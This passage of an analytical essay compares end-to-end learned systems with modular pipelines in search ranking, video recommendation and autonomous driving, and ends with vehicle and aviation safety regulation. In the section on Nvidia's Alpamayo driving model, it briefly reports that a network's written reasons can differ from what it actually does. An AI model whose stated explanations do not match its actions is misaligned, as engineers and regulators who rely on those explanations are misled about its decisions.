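Google's FastSearch, which relies on RankEmbed, may already bypass much of the hand-tuned formula. It supplies pages to the Gemini app and to Google's cloud customers. PPC Land reports, from the antitrust filings, that its results are faster but lower in quality than those of full Search, and that Google hasn't confirmed whether AI Mode uses it. If AI Mode does use it, learned ranking has gone further than Google's public descriptions suggest. *Google Now Has The Math To Rank Without An Index* (Forrester, 2026) discusses a more radical design, still being researched at Google DeepMind, in which a model would rank pages by generating the results itself.

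Even if the old formula survives, the new layers make it less useful for finding faults. An engineer can use the score table to explain why a page ranked first for "best herbicides for lawns", but not why the language model searched for that phrase, or why it took one sentence from the page and ignored the next.

### A video feed that replaced its cascade

Recommendation feeds, like search, must choose a few items from an enormous collection in a fraction of a second. The Chinese video company Kuaishou did this with a cascade of retrieval, rough ranking and full ranking, and then built a single model, OneRec, to replace it.

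In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model identifies each video by three codes, from coarse to fine, like the country, city and street in an address. With 1,000 codes at each level, there would be a billion combinations. An encoder reads the user's history, and a decoder generates the codes of videos to recommend, one code at a time. The system then looks up the matching videos. A separate reward model, which predicts how well users will respond, can choose among the candidates.

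The first live test covered 1% of the traffic on Kuaishou's main page. *OneRec* (2025) reports that total watch time rose by 1.68% compared with the cascade. A version with 100 million parameters had gained 0.57% and one with a billion had gained 1.21%, which fits the view that end-to-end systems improve with scale. The rest of the increase came from further training on users' preferences.

The later, larger test had more mixed results. On its own, OneRec only matched the cascade, with time spent in the app up by 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite. The gains rose to 0.54% and 1.24% when the reward model chose among OneRec's candidates, so nearly all the improvement came with a separate selection step.

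The new design had a much clearer advantage in cost. OneRec's operating expenses were 10.6% of the old pipeline's. The old pipeline had used more than half its serving resources to store and move data, and its ranking model used only about a tenth of its chips' computing power, compared with 28.8% for OneRec. OneRec handled about a quarter of all requests. If the expense figure applies per request, moving that quarter would have cut the total bill by about 22%.

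Kuaishou has also applied the method to search with *OneSearch* (2025), which takes a shopper's query and directly outputs products. The model alone performed about as well as the whole cascade, and Kuaishou used it for all searches made from product pages, half of those in its shopping mall and a fifth of those on its shopping homepage. Search therefore does not inherently require a modular pipeline.

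By 2026, however, some of these models had become modules. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes Kuaishou's Brazilian app, where OneRec retrieves candidates and separate stages then rank and re-rank them. OneRec's candidates make up 57% of the videos shown. Engineers added decoders for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with a fixed quota, and users spent 0.37% longer in the app than with a single decoder. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that Kuaishou tested on 5% of the traffic in part of its local-services section. The model raised revenue most when it both retrieved items and supplied information to OneRec.

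### Why web search is different

Speed alone can't explain Google's formula. Kuaishou's OneRec answers more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second. Web search is harder, because Google's index is perhaps a hundred or more times larger than Kuaishou's collection and some models are too slow to run on every query. Those limits are a reason to use a cascade, but Microsoft showed long ago that a cascade's scoring stage can be learned and still be fast.

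Google has plenty of data on user behaviour. According to a slide shown at the trial, it gained a billion new examples a day. At that rate, users supplied as many examples every minute and a half as Google had ratings from people, which was about a million. But a click on a result does not mean the result was right. According to another slide, ranking purely by what users want to click would promote clickbait and pornography. Clicks also favour whatever Google already shows first. The Noisy Channel's *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008) noted that the company relied on raters instead of clicks to judge its results.

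Feeds have no correct answers either. The OneRec team writes that nobody has defined a "good" recommendation well and that Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals. But watch time is close to what a video company wants, whereas clicks are a poorer measure of what a search engine is supposed to provide, because people also click on false medical advice. Google's slides proposed predicting clicks, boosting the pages likely to get them, and patching the problems. That plan needs separate corrections for quality and relevance, but it would work equally well if the main score were learned.

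Manipulation gives engineers a stronger reason to want a formula they can read. Kim described content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic, which led Google to set up its page quality team. Website owners study the ranking and change their pages to exploit it, so a model trained on older pages has no examples of a new trick. An engineer who can see which signal the trick inflates can respond before there are enough examples to retrain the model. Video makers and sellers also try to exploit Kuaishou's models, but Kuaishou hosts their material and can remove it.

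Google's search for its own employees is a useful comparison, because few people inside a company write pages to deceive its search engine. Google Cloud says a small team there uses learned ranking, trains it only on usage data, and needs no hand-adjusted formulas or human raters. Internal search is also smaller and attracts no press coverage when it fails, so manipulation may not be the only reason web search is built differently. A readable formula is also vulnerable to manipulation. Kim said that outsiders with Google's click and query data could easily work out the formula's curves.

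Google may be giving up little accuracy. In 2008 its learned model was only sometimes better than the formula, and since then the company has added learned signals without letting them determine the whole ranking. No public test has compared today's system with a fully learned one, so the loss could have grown. But Google's translation team probably had far more to gain when it switched in 2016. A search team that could get most of the benefit of deep learning and still find faults had much less reason to switch.

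## Autonomous driving: can end-to-end learning be safe without a driver?

A fault in a driverless car can kill someone who never agreed to ride in it. Even so, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. They use a jointly trained system with readable outputs and a separate validation layer. Tesla also runs driverless cars, on what it describes as a single network, but by September 2026 they had covered less than a hundredth of Waymo's June total.

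### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead and a cyclist is coming up on the left. A classic driving system deals with this in four stages.

1. **Perception** turns sensor readings into a list of objects: a stationary van 30 metres ahead, and a cyclist 5 metres behind who is moving at 20 kilometres an hour.
2. **Prediction** forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably pass the van on the left.
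3. **Planning** chooses a path, which here means waiting for the cyclist and then pulling out.
4. **Control** turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Nebot and Berrio Perez also list a mapping and localisation step, which works out where the car is on a stored map. Detailed maps already contain the lanes and junctions, so the perception step has less to detect.

End-to-end steering dates from ALVINN in 1989. Nvidia's 2016 car learned to steer from about 72 hours of human driving, and Nvidia reported that it steered itself for roughly 98% of a typical trip, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. In its simulator tests, Nvidia counted each human takeover as six seconds of lost autonomy. If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, 98% would mean a takeover every five minutes, which is a good result for a research car but not for a car with no driver to take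 over.

### What the companies say they have built

Waymo says its system has three large learned parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings and locates objects quickly. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, interprets the scene more slowly. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may find nothing in the way, while the vision-language model can suggest turning around. A world decoder takes the outputs of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. In training, the error signal passes back through all three parts. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

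The validation layer then checks the path. Waymo doesn't publish its rules, but Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* contains a rule that such a layer could use. It gives the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the car's reaction time. The car might accelerate at up to a before it reacts, and then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle in front might brake as hard as B. If both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 26 metres. A layer that applied this rule could reject any path that brought the car closer, whatever kind of network proposed it.

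The rule can fail if the measurements it uses are wrong. Waymo calls its layer independent, but also describes it as AI-based. In an earlier account, Waymo said that the main model supplies the objects used for safety checks, and that the world decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Unless the layer has other information, it could miss a pedestrian that the main model misses. Neither account gives the number of paths the layer blocks or the share of dangerous paths it lets through.

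Mobileye has described a more explicit way to combine components that may be wrong. A primary component makes a decision, a guardian accepts or rejects it, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each errs once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, the system errs about three times in a million. The design also avoids much of the needless braking that occurs when either of two sensors can stop the car. But the calculation has the same weakness as Mobileye's earlier argument for redundancy, because it assumes that errors are independent.

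Tesla and Wayve describe simpler designs. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's software replaced everything between the cameras and the car's controls with one neural network. Elluswamy's 2025 talk showed the network producing three-dimensional reconstructions of the scene, which engineers can inspect. It isn't publicly clear whether a separate component can block the network's commands.

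Wayve's diagram of its model includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it. In 2024, Wayve had written about an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional kinds of sensor, which sounds a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder.

Nvidia's Alpamayo, an open model announced in January 2026, takes in camera video and produces a path and a written reason for it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reported up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Nvidia's researchers also trained the model to make its actions match its reasons more closely, because a network can write one thing and do another. Engineers therefore shouldn't treat the text as a reliable log of the decision. For Mercedes-Benz cars, Nvidia runs a classical driving system alongside the learned one, and an evaluator selects which one to rely on.

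| Company | Design, as the company describes it | Separate check | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three jointly trained parts with readable objects and road elements | Yes, though it uses outputs from the main model | Driverless mileage and crash reports |
| Tesla | One network from cameras to controls | Not clear | Crash reports, with limited mileage |
| Wayve | One large driving model | A safety subsystem with few public details | Public rides in London with safety drivers |
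| Mobileye | Several components with redundant sensors | A guardian and written distance rules | Published mathematics |
| Nvidia | Video to a path and a written reason | A classical system running in parallel | An open model and its test results |

All these companies rely heavily on learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training for large driving models. In the first, the network imitates human drivers, so it picks up their habits and sees few emergencies. In the second, it practises on rare or dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and receives rewards for larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions. Elluswamy argued for end-to-end learning partly because people can't write down what good driving is. But someone still has to choose the rewards, so part of the problem of defining good driving moves from the car's code into its training.

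### Contests and simulators

Researchers test driving systems in two ways. In an open-loop test, a program compares the system's proposed path with the one a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the proposed path, and what happens next depends on the car's new position.

The difference matters because small errors build up. If a car drifts 2 centimetres further from its lane's centre every tenth of a second, after five seconds it is a metre off and may be in a position that its training examples never included. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path after each step, so it records an error of only 2 centimetres.

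The 2023 nuPlan contest showed how misleading open-loop tests can be. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry. Its rule-based planner follows the centre of the lane. It creates 15 candidate paths by combining five speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each for a few seconds, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. To also do well on the open-loop tests, the team added a network that adjusted only the later part of the path. The simulated car replanned before reaching that part, so it only ever drove the rule-based part.

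| Planner | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only | 54 | 86 |
| Rules only | 92 | 42 |
| Winning combination | 92 | 84 |

Scores are out of 100, and the closed-loop tests used traffic that reacted to the car. The planner that best matched human paths drove badly, while another drove well despite matching them poorly.

The contest gave every planner a correct list of objects, so it tested only the planning module and provides little evidence about end-to-end driving as a whole. Hallgarten and colleagues then tested rule-based and learned planners in unusual situations for a 2024 study, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, and found that neither kind handled them safely. For example, a planner that only follows its lane can't get past a crashed car blocking that lane.

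Learned planners have since caught up on the ordinary nuPlan tests, with help from rule-based refinement. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported that their network scored about 83 on its own in reactive traffic. When a rule-based step refined its paths, the score rose to about 93, slightly above the 2023 planner. As with Kuaishou's video feed, most of the gain came from combining a learned generator with a separate selection step.

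Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced UniAD in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. It combined tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one jointly trained network, which passed learned vectors between the parts. They found that training prediction alongside planning improved the plans. But UniAD's planning test was open-loop. Later that year, Zhai and colleagues showed that a small network given only the car's recent motion, and no camera images, could match such systems on the same data, although it did worse on collisions. In most of the recordings the car drives straight, so continuing as before is usually a good guess.

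*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested UniAD in closed loop on 220 short routes. UniAD scored below 50 out of 100 and completed fewer than one route in five without a failure. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) then reached 95 with another end-to-end system. That system, however, learned by imitating a modular, rule-based teacher that knew the exact position of every simulated vehicle. Much of the improvement came from hiding from the teacher any information the student's sensors couldn't supply, so that the student didn't have to imitate reactions to things it couldn't see. Nobody can build such a teacher for real streets, where no program knows the exact position of everything.

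Waymo tried a more monolithic design in EMMA, a 2024 research model built on Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and produces a path, a list of objects and a description of the road. According to Understanding AI, it handled complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, much better than a traditional modular system. But Waymo's researchers acknowledged that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing. Models of this kind can also respond slowly and report objects that aren't there. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

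Waymo's current cars use a successor to EMMA. A vision-language model does much of what EMMA did, and a faster sensor fusion encoder runs alongside it to measure distances. Waymo kept the large model for its general knowledge and added the encoder to handle what the model did badly.

None of these experiments changed only the architecture. They do show that a network's ability to copy human paths is weak evidence that it can drive, and that learned planners have often done best with a rule-based step or teacher.

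### Waymo's 271 million miles

In September 2026 Waymo updated its safety data to cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count as small as 3 could be affected by chance, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 9 crashes, would be 85% below the human figure. For crashes with any reported injury, the same calculation gives about 183, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

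The record can't yet show much about deaths. At the average American rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, too few to measure a difference precisely.

Waymo chose the methods here, although it publishes the data and the underlying crash reports are public. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, got a similar answer with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes by automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Because companies had to report even light scrapes, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

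Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of about 4.1 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 91% figure is better evidence of how well the cars drive, because being hit from behind depends more on the other driver.

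The exact percentages are uncertain for two reasons. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The results also depend heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo puts its injury crash rate there 90% below. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different years. For the IIHS figure, Teoh and colleagues also used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo adjusts for the parts of the city where its cars drive, which have more crashes.

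Still, both methods show a large reduction, so a system trained end to end can drive without a human more safely than people do, at least in these cities and with everything Waymo has put around the network. Neither method measures how safe the network would be alone.

### Tesla's smaller record

Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. By September the cars had passed one million unsupervised miles, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, from July 2025 to September 2026. Twenty-four happened without a monitor in the car: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

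That makes about 12 driverless crashes per million miles. This rate isn't comparable to Waymo's 1.3, which excludes the many crashes too minor to report to the police. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study, its rate would be about 2.6. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the lightest contacts in June 2025, which would put Tesla's comparable rate between 2.6 and 12 per million miles. The human rate of 4.1 falls inside that range, so we can't tell from these counts whether Tesla's robotaxis crash more or less often than people do.

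Crash counts leave out much of the detail in individual reports. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a September report about a car that drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour. A passenger later said they had sought medical care, and the report classes the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

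Tesla's newest vehicle, the two-seat Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in its first two months. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles an hour or less. Both crashes that caused injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board.

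On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than ten million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say how many of these were supervised. This total is the wrong denominator for the 24 driverless crashes, because it runs to December and may include miles on which a monitor could have prevented a crash. Using it would lower the rate from 12 to 2.4 crashes per million miles.

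Two million miles are also too few to measure serious harm. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 0.17 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so a human driver would have about a one in three chance of being in such a crash over two million miles. By the 3/N rule, Tesla would need about 18 million driverless miles without one to show that its cars do better than human drivers. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 cars in Tesla's fleet. If each drove 100 miles a day without a monitor, they would cover 18 million miles in four and a half months. At that rate, they would need more than five years to show a lower death rate than human drivers.

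Crash rates also miss dangerous habits that haven't hurt anyone yet. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. It lists four reports and no crashes. Koopman has a similar worry about a car that drives past stopped school buses but has a good overall crash record. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

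### Why the miles can't settle the argument

The two companies differ in too many other ways for Waymo's record to show that its partly modular design is better, though many people read it that way.

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. If a Tesla hit something in fog that radar would have detected, the crash would be evidence against using only cameras, but not necessarily against end-to-end learning. A company could train one end-to-end network on data from all three kinds of sensor, or build a modular system that used only cameras. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, which help when visibility is poor.

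The cars drive in different places as well. Most Tesla robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, and more than half of Waymo's miles come from California. Both companies operate in Austin, but their service areas, streets and hours there may differ.

Cars described as driverless can receive different kinds of remote help. In five of Tesla's crashes, according to Motorhead, a remote operator was driving the car. In four of these, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes such a crash. Waymo's remote staff advise the car instead of steering it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one Tesla report that classes a crash as a remote operator collision. The network shouldn't be blamed for the operator's steering, but it hasn't fully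 replaced a human driver if it gets stuck and needs one to take over.

The crash reports make comparison harder because nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and companies had removed some entirely. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage by city, but other companies publish little or none, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them.

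Wayve's public rides in London can't show whether its model is safe without a driver, because safety drivers are still in the cars. A ride without a crash might mean that the model drove well or that the safety driver stepped in. The number of interventions would be more informative, but only with a clear rule for when drivers should intervene.

### Waymo's safety bar

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end designs don't meet the company's "safety bar" for a service as large as Waymo's. He argued that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car can't start over after a mistake the way a chatbot can.

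Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone else, so his claim deserves weight. But the company gave no failure rates for the systems it tried, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell or whether more training would have helped. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with years of driverless data.

Waymo's rivals also have few measurements to support their case. Kendall says hybrids often combine the faults of both designs. Elluswamy says modular systems have a low performance ceiling, but Waymo's record makes that hard to accept if he includes systems as modular as Waymo's. The rivals' argument about cost is more convincing. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware on a Waymo car costs roughly ten times as much as the hardware on a comparable Tesla. A cheaper system that was somewhat less safe than Waymo's but much safer than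 human drivers could prevent more deaths if it were used on many more roads, though Tesla has not yet shown that its system is that safe.

The two sides also disagree less than either makes it sound. Waymo says its early collection of specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became "modular spaghetti" that it couldn't maintain as the service grew. It now wants to learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors", a view close to Sutton's and Elluswamy's. Understanding AI suggests that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's. It also expects Wayve to need parts that are easier to test as it approaches commercial service.

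The first view, that end-to-end learning wins once there is enough data, explains much of how Waymo's main model has changed. It doesn't explain why Waymo still calls its separate check "non-negotiable" after 200 million driverless miles. The second view does, because it predicts that makers of products that can kill people will keep such a check however much data they have. But it also predicts that the check will be independent, and Waymo's public descriptions don't make clear whether it is.

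Waymo could provide much better evidence than any comparison with Tesla by publishing how often the validation layer blocks a path and what would probably have happened otherwise. Suppose the layer blocks one path every 10,000 miles, and simulations show that one in 100 of those paths would have led to a serious crash. The main model alone would then have one serious crash per million miles from this cause, about five times the human rate, and the service would be safer than human drivers only because of the check. If only one blocked path in 10,000 would have led to a serious crash, the model would already be much safer than human drivers even without the check, and Thirumalai's safety bar would be higher still.

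## Do regulation and liability require modules?

Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable", but no federal rule in the United States requires one. A law could favour modules by requiring them outright, or by requiring evidence, such as the cause of each crash, that is easier to get from a system with readable parts. Many rules do neither and leave the design to the company.

### What the UN adopted in June 2026

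On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over.

The UN Regulation and the global regulation differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve vehicles before sale treat UN Regulations as binding and recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to use it. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that the United States, China and the EU all voted for the global regulation.

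Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both texts require four things of the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system, with documented and audited procedures for finding and reducing risks, from development until the car leaves service. It must write a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. It must also monitor the cars in use. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and yearly safety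 data.

Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on these procedures than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for a child who runs out from between parked vehicles. It could support the claim with the detector's miss rate and the planner's braking record if the system is modular, or with thousands of simulated and staged runs of the whole car if the system is a single network. An assessor can accept either, though the modular evidence would also show which part was weak.

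### Architecture, recording and explanation

The texts prescribe no architecture. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft set no numerical performance requirements and mandated no specific technology. US carmakers quoted the draft's principle of being "performance based and technology neutral" in comments from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026).

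Under one clause, the system must "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter to its driving. A system can meet this requirement without a perception module, because a tester can judge detection by the response. A network that stops for a goose has detected it for this purpose, even if it keeps no list of objects. An annex describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians, and at a meeting in May some experts questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects.

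The rules do require a data recorder. Sidley says investigators must be able to retrieve the data in standard formats, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. A recorder that stores what the car did and when can help establish responsibility, and a monolithic model can supply that record as easily as a pipeline. Explaining why the car did it is harder. Manufacturers have to investigate safety-related events and learn from them, and readable intermediate outputs would save them a lot of work.

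Japan raised this problem in October 2026 in a paper on driving systems that use a single AI model from perception to decision. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the paper's concerns are limited visibility into decisions, trouble reproducing behaviour and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then amend the rules if the discussion supports it. The regulators who wrote the 2026 texts have therefore left the question open.

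The mandate of the group that will revise the texts may limit what it can require. The group must decide by consensus, keep its proposals technology neutral and deliver drafts by January 2029. A ban on monolithic models would be hard to reconcile with neutrality, but a neutrally worded rule could still favor modules. For example, modules would make it much easier to meet a requirement that every manufacturer be able to reproduce a crash and identify its cause.

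Software updates raise a similar issue because retraining creates a new system version that needs fresh validation and assessment, according to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. A company that retrains one module could argue that much of its existing evidence still holds, although later modules may have adapted to the old version's mistakes. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI instead, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update, which would remove some of the advantage of modules.

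The UK has asked in a paper whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, as they already do for tyres and lighting. This would suit a supplier such as Wayve. The UK expects that the requirements would be hard to split between the supplier and the carmaker, and that legal responsibility would be unclear. The boundary would be between the driving system and the vehicle, so the model inside the driving system could still be monolithic.

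### An older rule that end-to-end systems break

End-to-end designs have more trouble with UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. In *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), two officials at the Dutch vehicle authority, say that end-to-end systems may not meet all of its requirements.

They give two reasons. Engineers sometimes can't practically hold such a system to specific limits, and the traditional tests assume that a car will behave the same way each time. If a rule capped how sharply a car could steer, for example, a programmer could add the cap to a hand-written planner in one line. A network trained on human driving might almost always stay under the cap, but no line of code would guarantee it. Engineers could add a limiter after the network, which would be a very small module,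 but the car might then be unable to swerve when it should.

Manufacturers can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law when a new technology conflicts with an existing rule. They have to explain why it conflicts, describe how they will make the car at least as safe as the rule would, and present test results that prove it. The Dutch authority then checks the evidence in simulation, on a track and on public roads. At first, an approval covers only one member state, and the authority reviews how software updates affect the exemption.

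This is the clearest case of a vehicle rule that favours pipelines. Its fixed limits and repeatable tests suit hand-written components, although it never mentions modules. The exemption lets a manufacturer substitute other evidence but requires more testing and closer supervision. The newer rules for driverless cars give engineers more freedom to choose a design than this rule, which covers cars with a driver.

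### Safety requirements for each component

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for failures in electronics and software, comes closer to assuming modules. It is voluntary, though carmakers commonly expect suppliers to follow it. Engineers list hazards, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian, and rate each by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings produce a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then turn each hazard into safety requirements and assign each requirement to a component, which must meet the same level.

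A single network can be a component under this scheme, but it would have to meet all its requirements at the strictest level assigned to any of them. The usual ways of showing this, such as reviewing code against its design, reveal little about millions of learned parameters.

The standard lets engineers get round this problem by splitting a level D requirement between two components, provided each could satisfy it alone and their failures are sufficiently independent. In the most uneven split, the main component needs only ordinary quality control and the other must meet level D in full. A company could therefore use a huge network to drive and a small, simple checker to stop it from doing anything dangerous. Like the argument from rare failures, this supports a separate check but not the classic pipeline. A checker that relied on the main network's list of obstacles probably wouldn't count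 as independent.

ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, and a network that ignores a goose because it never learned to recognise one isn't malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses such shortcomings. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers both insufficient for self-driving cars and recommends adding standards built around a safety case. The industry's advice is thus moving, like the UN's, from requirements on components to an argument about the whole car.

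### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable so that a company can check for itself whether a car complies. NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect or a false certification. No federal safety standard covers how well a car drives itself.

Regulators also examine issues that don't depend on whether the driving software is modular. On the day Tesla's Cybercab entered service in September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It is examining the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards don't apply to a car without pedals, a steering wheel or mirrors. The summary of the query doesn't mention the neural network. The question about the missing pedals would be the same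 if Tesla replaced its network with a classic four-stage pipeline or Waymo's design.

The global regulation won't change this by itself, because each country decides through its own process what to adopt, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that safety management systems and safety cases regulate a company's internal processes, whereas American standards traditionally measure the vehicle. It also complained that nobody has defined how to measure a competent and careful driver. Consumer Reports (2026) had the opposite worry, that without independent review a safety case would become an "unreviewed" statement by the manufacturer about itself. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

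Consumer Reports also found that 59% of American adults strongly support a "vision test" for self-driving cars. The survey described a test of detecting and responding together, which a monolithic model could pass by driving well. If regulators instead tested detection separately, a manufacturer would need a readable perception output, and the law would for the first time require something like a module.

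### Aviation, where engineers trace every line

DO-178C is the standard that aviation regulators accept for software on aircraft. It grades software by what could happen if it failed. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers have to meet 71 objectives. They break the aircraft's requirements down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and trace each of those to the source code that implements it. They must also be able to trace all the code back to requirements that justify it.

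Suppose a requirement lets reverse thrust deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it. An engineer can point to the line of code that checks both conditions. At level A, tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with the aircraft on the ground but reverse thrust not selected, and one with reverse thrust selected in the air.

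Suppose a network with ten million learned numbers has to recognise a runway in fog. That requirement can be traced only to all ten million numbers together. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because a typical network runs the same multiplications on every picture. A test with one sunny photograph could exercise the entire program without checking whether it works in fog.

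Splitting the network into modules would only partly solve this. Engineers could trace the fog requirement to the perception network and not the planner, but they couldn't trace it any further inside that network. DO-178C therefore favours code written by people and is an obstacle to learned components of any kind. A pipeline of three neural networks would fail in much the same way as one.

In November 2025, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, building on an approach it calls learning assurance. Instead of tracing a requirement to particular lines of code, developers would show that their data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will use the network, that they controlled the training, and that the network performs well on data it hasn't seen. The proposal also covers explanations for the system's users. It applies to AI that assists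 people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Aviation is the strictest of these fields, and even there the regulator is proposing to accept a different kind of evidence rather than ban large networks.

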